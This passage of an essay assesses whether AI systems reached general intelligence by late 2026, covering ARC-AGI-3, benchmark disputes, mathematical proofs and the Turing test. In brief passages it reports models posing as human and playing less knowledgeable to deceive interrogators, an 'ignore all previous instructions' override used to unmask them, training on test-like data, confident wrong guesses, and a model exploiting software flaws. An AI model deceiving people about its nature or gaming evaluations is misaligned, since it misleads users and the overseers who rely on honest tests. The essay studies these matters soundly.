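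### Skill that data can buy

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, took a more practical approach in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can produce it with enough training data or hand-written rules. For example, OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, had practised for the equivalent of about 45,000 years. When OpenAI let the public play against it, within days some teams found ways to beat it repeatedly.

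Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. His full formula is complicated, but its core is an average over tasks of

generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how far a task goes beyond what the system has practised. Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same level at a new card game, one after 20 games and the other after 20,000. The faster learner is more intelligent on this definition. If programmers write a winning strategy into a third system, it needs no practice, but the strategy counts as prior knowledge.

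The definition captures a common complaint about language models. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the entire internet. Chollet's measure lowers a model's score for all that reading. But Chollet defined his three quantities using the same kind of complexity as Legg and Hutter, so nobody can calculate them exactly either.

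Chollet also deliberately kept people as a reference point. He thought that intelligence is always relative to some range of tasks, and he chose the human range. He wanted tests in which people and machines rely on the same prior knowledge, and he limited it to what psychologists call core knowledge, such as knowing that objects persist and that some things act with a purpose. In his own test, now called ARC-AGI-1, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second.

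The puzzles were hard to solve from memory because each was unique. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles, and the best entry in 2024 solved 53.5%. But in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation suspects that the leading models later trained, intentionally or not, on enormous numbers of similar puzzles. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used the test's colour code, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta, although the prompt had not mentioned it. A developer can have a model generate, solve and check millions of such puzzles, and then train it on the solutions. Skill gained this way is weak evidence of how efficiently the model learns.

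### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games, called environments. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and can use up to five keys, an undo key and clicks on the grid. There are no instructions, so the player must work out what the keys do, what the rules are and what counts as winning. Nothing moves until the player acts, so reflexes do not help. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols. Except on the easy opening levels, random play should solve a level at most once in 10,000 attempts. Twenty-five games are public, and the other 110 are private and use largely different rules, so practice on the public games should help less with them.

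The score depends on the number of actions a player takes. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the machine takes a actions, it scores (h/a)², up to a cap slightly above 100%. A machine that takes 20 actions when the baseline is 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Unfinished levels score nothing, and later levels count for more. The machine can compute for any length of time between actions. The score therefore measures how much experience of a game a player needs, which is only one part of Chollet's definition.

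To set the baseline, ARC Prize paid members of the public to play at a test centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, once each, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. The baseline for a level is now the median number of actions among the people who completed it. It was originally the second-best player's number, but ARC Prize found that this depended too much on luck.

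ARC Prize often states that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least one person solved each game. In its published results for the 25 public games, people succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on these games.

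In a forum comment in *momom2's Shortform*, momom2 accused the foundation of choosing its metrics to guarantee high human scores and of making superhuman play impossible to measure. The first charge is partly fair. The baseline excludes everyone who gave up on a level, so on hard levels it compares a machine only with the people who finished. The second is true of the score, which is capped, but action counts still show whether a machine beats people by a wide margin.

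### Two scores for the same model

The best model scored 0.5% when ARC-AGI-3 came out. ARC Prize tested all models with the same minimal harness, the software that connects a model to the games. Its prompt was an instruction to win, and it carried each of the model's replies over to the next turn. ARC Prize excluded harnesses made for these games because scores obtained with them partly measure the designers' intelligence. It had evidence of this from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, whose score on a variant of one game rose from 0% to 97.1% with a harness built at Duke University. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without that harness.

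In July 2026 OpenAI objected that ARC-AGI-3's minimal harness was lowering models' scores. The harness deleted the private reasoning of OpenAI's models after every action, and deleted the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

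The foundation then tested GPT-6 Astra both ways on 55 private games and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the standard setup, where the model chooses which notes to carry forward, Astra's best score was 62.7%. With an adapter that keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long records, its best score was 99.9%. These two scores come from different reasoning settings. At the highest setting, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, uses the 99.9% figure and describes the benchmark as saturated.

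The 99.9% figure is the better basis for a comparison with people, because people who play these games remember what they were thinking a moment ago. In the standard setup, a model loses its thoughts after each move and keeps only its notes. If people played under the same conditions and did badly, their scores would not show that they were slow to learn new games. The adapter also gives no hints about the games, which makes it quite different from a harness designed to beat them. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the point in its title, because the adapter supplied memory but Astra still had to work out the games.

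The 62.7% figure shows how well a model can judge what it will need later and write it down, which ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to do. It also allows comparisons between companies whose systems manage memory differently. Even this lower score may beat the average person's, though OpenAI's estimate of 48% for that average is for the public games and so is not directly comparable. ARC Prize's paper describes the private games as harder, but its testing policy describes the public games as harder than the set it used for Astra.

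The reasons for the gap are not entirely clear. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter, 34 points above the best standard result, as The Next Web noted. At that setting, there should be little private reasoning to keep. Much of the benefit may therefore come from how the adapter preserves the record of the game, but the published results do not separate this effect from that of keeping private reasoning.

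Astra also needed little experience of each game. With the adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions even after machines learned to finish the games. In its notes, Astra invented a compact shorthand for each game's objects and rules, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2".

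Astra looks less efficient if one counts other resources. The standard run cost about $26,000, or roughly $475 a game, while the foundation paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they won. Chollet's definition of intelligence also takes into account the experience a system gained before the test. OpenAI had been working with the public games since at least July, and the published results do not show whether Astra had trained on similar games.

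Other companies soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists November 2026 scores of 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2. The list does not specify the setup, but *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with an adapter. Smaller models remained far behind, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% in October.

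When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that success on the benchmark would not prove AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A machine must be able to learn the benchmark's games efficiently to meet this definition, but it could do so and still be unable to learn to run a shop. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result, while most human work is less clearly defined and less predictable.

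The limits of the games were obvious from the start, so this is not just an excuse to deny machines credit. But ARC Prize designs its tests to measure whatever gap remains between machines and people, and replaces them as machines catch up, so its newest test will nearly always show machines behind. In the spring, the foundation presented its human data as evidence that AGI had not arrived. The leading models have since closed that gap, and the foundation is considering tests of open-ended innovation.

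### Fast adaptation instead of generality

Goldfeder and colleagues, including the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, propose replacing generality as a goal with superhuman adaptable intelligence, which can learn to outperform people at any task people can do and can also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure it by how fast it learns. They consider Chollet's definition the closest to theirs but reject his view that people should be the benchmark, because a system that improves by playing against itself can surpass people without imitating them.

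They expect specialised systems to do best because resources are limited. A system that predicts the shapes of proteins and also folds laundry will probably be worse at proteins than one that does nothing else. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold succeeded at predicting protein shapes because it was designed and trained for that one task.

Their case against AGI starts from the claim that human intelligence is not general:

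1. General intelligence would be able to adapt to any task.
2. People adapt well only to the kinds of task they evolved to handle.
3. So human intelligence is not general.

Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever. A program that plays much better than he does on a modern computer is not particularly hard to write. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that people in general are bad at it.

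Evidence about how well people play chess doesn't show how broad a range of things they can learn. People didn't evolve to play chess, read or do long division, yet most children can learn all three. Goldfeder and colleagues could answer that chess relies on evolved abilities such as planning, but they would then need a way to tell in advance which tasks fall within the evolved range. If every task people can learn counts as one they evolved to handle, no evidence could count against the second premise.

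Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that the first premise confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, the brain is general in the way a Turing machine is, because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues replied that real people have little time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

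That reply is correct, but it applies to computers as well as to brains. Most rules that assign a yes or a no to every string of 100 bits have no pattern, so the only way to learn one is to memorise about 10³⁰ separate answers. Neither a brain nor a computer could do this. If general intelligence requires it, nothing can be generally intelligent, and the word "general" has no use. People normally use the word less strictly. A computer can be general-purpose even though it cannot determine, for every program, whether it will stop.

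Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which holds that no learning method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. That average gives patternless problems the same weight as the rest. The problems people want solved usually have patterns, and one method can be good at a great many of those. Legg and Hutter's definition gives almost no weight to patternless environments, because they are complex, so the theorem does not show that general intelligence in their sense is unachievable.

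Speed of learning is worth measuring, but it does not remove the difficulties of the human standard. Someone still has to choose which tasks a system should learn, to what level, and whether to measure speed in actions, hours or dollars. Astra learned the games in fewer actions than people but at a far higher cost. The proposal also relies on human performance as the level to exceed, and on people to judge which other tasks are useful, a term that Goldfeder and colleagues leave undefined. Its goal is more demanding than most definitions of AGI, because a system must be able to exceed people at every task they can do.

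The results on ARC-AGI-3 also count against the prediction by Goldfeder and colleagues about language models. Such models produce text one small piece at a time, and LeCun has argued that their errors accumulate. If each step has a probability e of going wrong, the chance that n steps all go right is (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, the chance of making no errors in 500 steps is less than 1%. Goldfeder and colleagues infer that language models are brittle in long interactions. But the formula assumes that a model never corrects a mistake. Astra was still accurately tracking turns and positions more than 700 frames into one game. It is a general-purpose model, and it learned unfamiliar games from less experience than people needed. Goldfeder and colleagues expected such fast adaptation to come from specialised systems.

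## How far machines match people in late 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the launch briefing, Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He ended with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* pointed out that this was his second such announcement of the year. Nvidia had an obvious interest in the claim, because OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of its processors (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*).

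Neither man tied his claim to a definition or a test. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* recounts that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Brockman's reason was that Astra can operate a computer, often at superhuman speed. But Altman, his chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). In the same article, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales made a testable prediction. He was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

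### Astra and the proposed tests

A week after the launch, the AGI Society checked Astra against the tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence since 1950, and found that none of them was generally accepted. Most of its figures for Astra came from OpenAI, whose launch tables also give scores for rival models.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Astra | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
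| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems with checkable answers | 97.6% | 87.8% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Carry out tasks in desktop software by screen, mouse and keyboard | 72.6% | 70.2% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complete professional tasks from many occupations | 59.3% | 55.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert questions in many academic subjects, with tools | 57.2% | 65.0% |
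| AutomationBench | Automate office processes that need many linked steps | 41.4% | 31.4% |

The rivals in the last column are all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Astra's OSWorld score comes from a subset of tasks that work without the internet. It includes partial credit, so a model that did half of every task could score 50% without finishing any.

A bigger problem is that OpenAI's tables give no human scores, so 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam might be better or worse than a typical professional's score. Low scores can be misleading, since the skilled programmers in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* failed about half of their longer tasks, and so can high scores if the questions are easy for models but impossible for most people.

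Some of the proposed tests had no result for Astra. The society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace test, in which a machine has to produce something that its designers cannot explain from its design. OpenAI's launch results all came from software, so they do not show whether Astra could make coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

The society also warned against crediting one system with another's achievements. Within days of the two declarations, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. An unreleased model stronger than Astra found the proof, and Astra put it into a form a computer could check. The proof is good evidence of what OpenAI can build, but weaker evidence of what the model Brockman and Huang were describing can do.

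Marcus preferred a test of ten tasks that he had devised with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. They agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. One task is to turn ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check, which models now do. Another is to write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. Forrester, a consultancy, objected that several of the tasks describe superintelligence and that Marcus, who had helped write Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, was moving the goalposts. The objection is fair if the standard is what one person can do, because hardly anyone could do eight of the ten.

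OpenAI has since released a stronger model. Its announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says the model is better at demanding tasks and produces less text. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that in November it led GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks in eleven fields such as chip design, law and biology, but did badly at software engineering. The original Astra had a similar weakness. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that it scored a record 170 points on the mathematics index of the research group Epoch AI, but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on the software index by 164 to 167.

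### The strongest results

Machines have most clearly gone beyond people in mathematics. When OpenAI launched Astra, it published two results about prime numbers that Astra had helped find. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered this bound to 240, and Astra helped lower it to 186. The second result is a better bound on unusually large gaps between primes. It improves a term that nobody had managed to change for over 80 years.

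In November, AI settled much more famous questions. On the 20th, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and implies that a standard estimate of the number of primes below x is off by little more than the square root of x. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The mathematician Michael Rubinstein used separate computer checks to confirm both this proof and a 76,000-line version in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

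Three days after Alpöge's release, Anthropic and then OpenAI published AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about which calculations have shortcuts. For a 2 × 2 table of numbers with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For an n × n table, both have n! terms when written out in full, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ when n is 20. A shortcut gives the determinant in only a few thousand steps at that size. The proofs establish that the permanent has no such shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any power of n. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both proofs have versions in Lean.

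Machines have done what no person had managed on these problems, so they rank at the top of any percentile scale. But the result on the Riemann hypothesis was joint work. Alpöge guided the approach for much of the way, before Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathematics also differs from work such as bookkeeping, where a model that failed ninety-nine times in a hundred would be useless. In mathematics one correct proof is enough, because Lean can pick it out from ninety-nine failed ones, which waste only computing time.

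Astra is also very strong at breaking into computers. In one of OpenAI's tests, it found and used two previously unknown software flaws. Models have also improved quickly at games. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty.

Forecasting gives a cleaner comparison with people, because both sides answer the same questions and nobody knows the answers beforehand. The forecasting platform Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from 20 points in spring 2025. Professionals are a demanding standard, since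 most people would presumably do much worse. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that in September AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before.

### Questions that people find easy

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) instead collected 544 easy questions that models get wrong. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change names, order or layout but need the same skill.

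The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which takes sixteen correct answers. They gave each model six tries at every question and calculated the chance that four tries picked at random would all be correct. If a model gets one question wrong once in six tries, only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four tries avoid the mistake, so its score for the whole family falls from 1 to 1/3. The five best models averaged 86% on this measure.

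The results suggest that many of the 18 models are erratic. Across all of them, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got right on some tries and wrong on others. But the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8% right on one try and 92.4% on the stricter measure. If its errors had been random, the stricter score would have been about 70% (0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70). It failed roughly the same eleven questions nearly every time and was otherwise very consistent.

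People do less well on the benchmark than its name suggests. Four people tried the original question in each family, using only pen and paper, and Kelly and colleagues kept a family only if at least three of them got it right. Even on the remaining questions, a single person was right 90.8% of the time, which is below the top models' scores. Nobody tested whether people could give sixteen correct answers in a row. Someone who made random slips at that rate would manage it for only about 21% of families, though real people's slips are probably not random. The benchmark therefore shows that the best models are less reliable than one would expect from systems that can prove famous theorems, but not that they are less reliable than people.

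The researchers kept a question only if at least one of a panel of models available in mid-2026 got it wrong, so the set exaggerates how often models fail at everyday tasks. Most of the 18 models came out after the questions were written, but they may share the weaknesses of earlier models.

People and models tended to struggle with different kinds of question. Across 19 kinds, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Models did badly at counting objects and reading text in images, which were among the easiest tasks for people. Visual perception errors made up 73% of the models' wrong answers. The two largest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31%) and miscounted objects (23%).

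Longer reasoning does little to fix visual errors. When the researchers turned down the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, its stricter score fell by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3 on visual ones, presumably because a model that misreads a picture bases its reasoning on the misreading. Not all the errors were visual. In 8% of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of an altered puzzle, such as a well-known riddle with its key condition changed.

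*HumanSightBench* (2026) also points to perception as a weakness. It has 2,876 visual questions, all of which people had solved. The strongest of eight models got 65.6% right when allowed three tries at each. But the weakness varies a lot between models. On the visual families in Humanity's First Exam, GPT-6.2 Astra got 90% on the stricter score and Claude Fable 5.2 got 62%. The original Astra got about 3% of all the exam's questions wrong on a single try, so Walsh's prediction probably still holds, although the testers were not eight-year-olds.

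### Guessing

Models also differ in what they do when they don't know a fact. The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model didn't answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. A model that answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines the other 20 has a rate of 20 out of 40, or 50%.

GPT-6.2 Astra's rate was 59% in November, according to the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In October, the rate was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, according to the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). A low rate does not mean that a model knows more, because a model that declined every question would score 0%.

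There are no comparable figures for people, who also guess. When Kelly and colleagues tried out a question about an event that never happened, three of the four testers named a real treaty. But a good professional asked for a fact will often say "I'd have to look that up", which is hard to reconcile with a rate of 59%. The range from 4% to 59% also suggests that guessing is avoidable in language models.

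### Office work

Testing whether models can do a job is harder, because someone has to judge the work. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own routine, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles, and marked the results by the standards it applies to its staff. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the marking criteria on average. Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

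Eleven tasks from one research organisation are a small sample, and its staff may be better than typical office workers. But the gap between these results and the mathematical ones is large, and Hong and colleagues give three reasons why benchmark scores tend to overstate how well models do real work. Designers often set the difficulty by what earlier models could do, without comparing the results with people's. They favour tasks that are easy to mark. And developers sometimes train models specifically for the benchmark. In Epoch's tasks, the model also has to gather background and work with several tools to find out what the job requires before doing it.

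A system that scores 65% may be worth much less than 65% of an employee. If its report meets two-thirds of the criteria, someone has to find and fix the failures, and for some reports that takes as long as writing a new one.

### Which definitions this profile meets

Current models perform very unevenly compared with people. The best outperform nearly everyone at research mathematics and finding software flaws, and roughly match professionals at forecasting. They do much worse than good employees at office tasks with many steps. In visual perception, most current models still miss things that people see at a glance, though the best one rarely does. Whether this counts as human-level performance depends on the definition.

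| Definition | Does the profile meet it? |
|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: breadth | Yes, and 2023 models did too |
| Morris and colleagues: "competent" AGI | Possibly |
| Mollick: most experts, most intellectual tasks on a computer | Almost |
| OpenAI's charter | Not on present evidence |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No |
| Nilsson's employment test | No |

The case for the first definition, as Agüera y Arcas told Musser, is that predicting text requires so much knowledge of the world that a system which masters it gains an open-ended range of abilities. He contrasts this with people, who can lose their language through brain damage and still play chess or do mathematics. The argument is persuasive about breadth, but it puts a 2023 chatbot and GPT-6.2 Astra in the same category, so it doesn't help decide whether anything changed in September 2026.

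Current models may well reach Morris and colleagues' "competent" level on most tasks done in text. This is hard to confirm because few of the scores can be compared with results for skilled adults. The results on Epoch's tasks are evidence against it.

Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, sets the bar in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) at a system as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. This leaves out physical work, dealing with people and, as he concedes, most actual jobs. He judges that Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" meets this bar and that its gaps are no longer simple errors or made-up facts. He is probably too generous about simple errors, since Fable 5.2 scored only 74% on the stricter measure in Humanity's First Exam.

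Hendrycks and colleagues require full marks in all ten of their abilities, which include vision and recalling facts without making them up. Models fail this standard in different ways. Gemini 4 Argon hardly ever guesses, but its stricter score on the visual families was only 67%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90% on those families but guesses more than half the time when it doesn't know the answer. No single model has all the human-level abilities on a list made from the best result in each field.

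Nilsson's list of jobs includes dishwasher and roofer's helper, so a system that works only through a computer fails Nilsson's test however well it reasons. The definition in OpenAI's charter, which Brockman would presumably use, may exclude physical work. But it requires machines to outperform people, and Epoch's results suggest that the leading models do not yet equal good employees even at desk work.

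Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected in Information Age that deciding what the charter's "economically valuable work" includes is itself a value judgement. The choices benchmark designers make support her point. Kan and colleagues criticise Agents' Last Exam and a similar benchmark for choosing fields by their share of the economy or from an official list of occupations. Kan and colleagues instead chose fields where they expect advanced models to matter most, and left out government and real estate. A model could outperform people at most of the work on their list even if most workers did something that isn't on it.

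## The argument that broad performance is enough

Some philosophers and researchers think a machine that met any of these definitions would be intelligent, because being able to do what intelligent people do across enough fields is sufficient for intelligence. Turing gave the best-known version of this view.

### Turing's imitation game

Turing started with the question "Can machines think?" but replaced it with a game, because he thought that answering it from the ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think" would amount to taking an opinion poll. In the original version, a man and a woman exchange typed messages with an interrogator in another room, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. The machine does well if the interrogator goes wrong as often as when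 a man and a woman play.

In Turing's imitation game, typed messages hide the players' looks and voices, and the questions can cover almost any subject. Turing admitted that the game might be unfair to machines. A man pretending to be a computer would give himself away by his slow arithmetic, and similarly, a machine might lose because it thinks differently from people. He called this objection very strong, but it only matters when a machine loses.

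The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in 1949 that no machine equals a brain until it can write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and know that it has written it. Turing replied that, on the most extreme version of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. The same is true of people, because A can feel only A's thoughts. A may therefore believe that A thinks and B does not, while B believes the reverse. People avoid this endless argument by adopting "the polite convention that everyone thinks". Turing expected most of Jefferson's supporters to give up the objection rather than doubt that other people have minds.

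His reply shows that people do not insist on direct access to one another's thoughts, but not that they judge by behaviour alone, because anyone who meets a stranger also knows that the stranger has a human brain and was once a child. Much of the recent debate is about whether behaviour is enough without such background knowledge.

Turing also described a harder test, the oral examination, which examiners use to check whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, the examiner asks a machine that has written "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day" whether "a spring day" would do as well. The machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine says that the phrase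 means a typical winter's day. A machine that had only stored a good sonnet could not keep answering questions like these.

### GPT-4.5 plays the game

Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, tested this with 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants. Each interrogator messaged a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen, and after five minutes decided which was the person. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 of these games.

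In some games, Jones and Bergen prompted OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a 19-year-old who was a bit nerdy and introverted, liked video games, and didn't know much about the world or pretend to. It was to use some slang, leave out apostrophes and final full stops, and usually reply in fewer than five words. In other games, they told it to convince the interrogator that it was human and gave it some background information, but no character to play. For comparison, they included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules.

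| System | How often interrogators took it for the person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with the persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without it | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without it | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 seemed human more often than the real people it competed against. Even without it, GPT-4.5 met Turing's threshold, because interrogators identified it correctly only 64% of the time, below his figure of 70%. But they identified ELIZA, a very simple program, correctly only 77% of the time, which suggests the threshold is too low to be very informative.

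The persona helped partly by making the model look less knowledgeable. Interrogators were especially likely to be right when they judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something an AI would know. Turing foresaw a version of this, expecting a machine to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a system is, and intelligence only indirectly.

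The interrogators did not press very hard either. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Most games were what Rapaport, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, calls friendly conversation rather than aggressive probing. Interrogators did best when they said something bizarre or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions. The study is good evidence that a model can pass for a person in a short chat, but such a chat is much easier than Turing's oral examination.

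### The argument from fair comparison

In early 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued in the journal Nature that language models already have general intelligence. Going by Erika Johnson's account for the University of California and the published replies, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Individual people have general intelligence.
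2. We credit them with it because of how they behave, without examining their brains.
3. A fair comparison holds machines to the same standard.
4. Current language models meet that standard, both in ordinary conversation and at expert level.
5. So current language models have general intelligence.

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into tiers. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal results in olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. They judge that the leading models have reached both of these tiers. The top tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which hardly anyone achieves, so a machine can be generally intelligent without them.

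They also reject several common requirements because people don't meet them either. Models make things up, but people have false memories. Lacking a body shouldn't count against models either, since Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, also complains of double standards. In *Is There Anything “Artificial” About Artificial Intelligence?*, he told Crockett (2025) about a public debate with the AI scientist Melanie Mitchell, who said that language models lack common sense. He asked her three or four common-sense questions on stage, and she got one wrong.

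Philosophers objected in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* at Daily Nous. Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by the cognitive tasks people can do, yet call it anthropocentric to require control of a body. Their own definition is anthropocentric, so they need another reason to leave that ability out. Will Conner replied to the Hawking example that Hawking did have a body, and goals of his own. On the view Conner describes, a body matters because a generally intelligent system has to adapt to feedback from its surroundings, and the system also has to form new goals.

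A system can get feedback without a body, though. GPT-6 Astra got it from the games in ARC-AGI-3, where it also had to work out what counted as winning. ARC Prize did give it the overall aim of winning, but Chen and colleagues are probably right that choosing one's own aims is separate from intelligence. An assistant who could do almost anything, but only ever did what others asked, would still seem intelligent.

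### Do high scores show flexibility?

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus deny that current models meet the standard. In the long version of their reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they define general intelligence as flexible, reliable competence in unfamiliar situations. They consider test scores poor evidence of it because developers can train a model on a test, or on closely similar data, and the model may then do badly when conditions change slightly. They also cite economic evidence, such as an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years.

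The economic evidence is weak because productivity depends on how quickly firms adopt a technology and reorganise their work around it, and a company can employ very intelligent people and still lose money. Their point about training is much better. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made the same point in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), although they were arguing for the opposite conclusion. Passing a law exam, like playing chess well, is better evidence of a person's wider abilities than of a machine's.

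Suppose, for example, that 90% of people with broad legal ability pass an exam, and only 2% of people without it. If a candidate has a 50% chance of having the ability, a pass raises that to 98%. Now suppose narrow training lets 60% of models without broad ability pass, along with 90% of those that have it. A pass then raises the probability only from 50% to 60%. So someone who is more impressed by a person's score than by a machine's identical score is not necessarily prejudiced.

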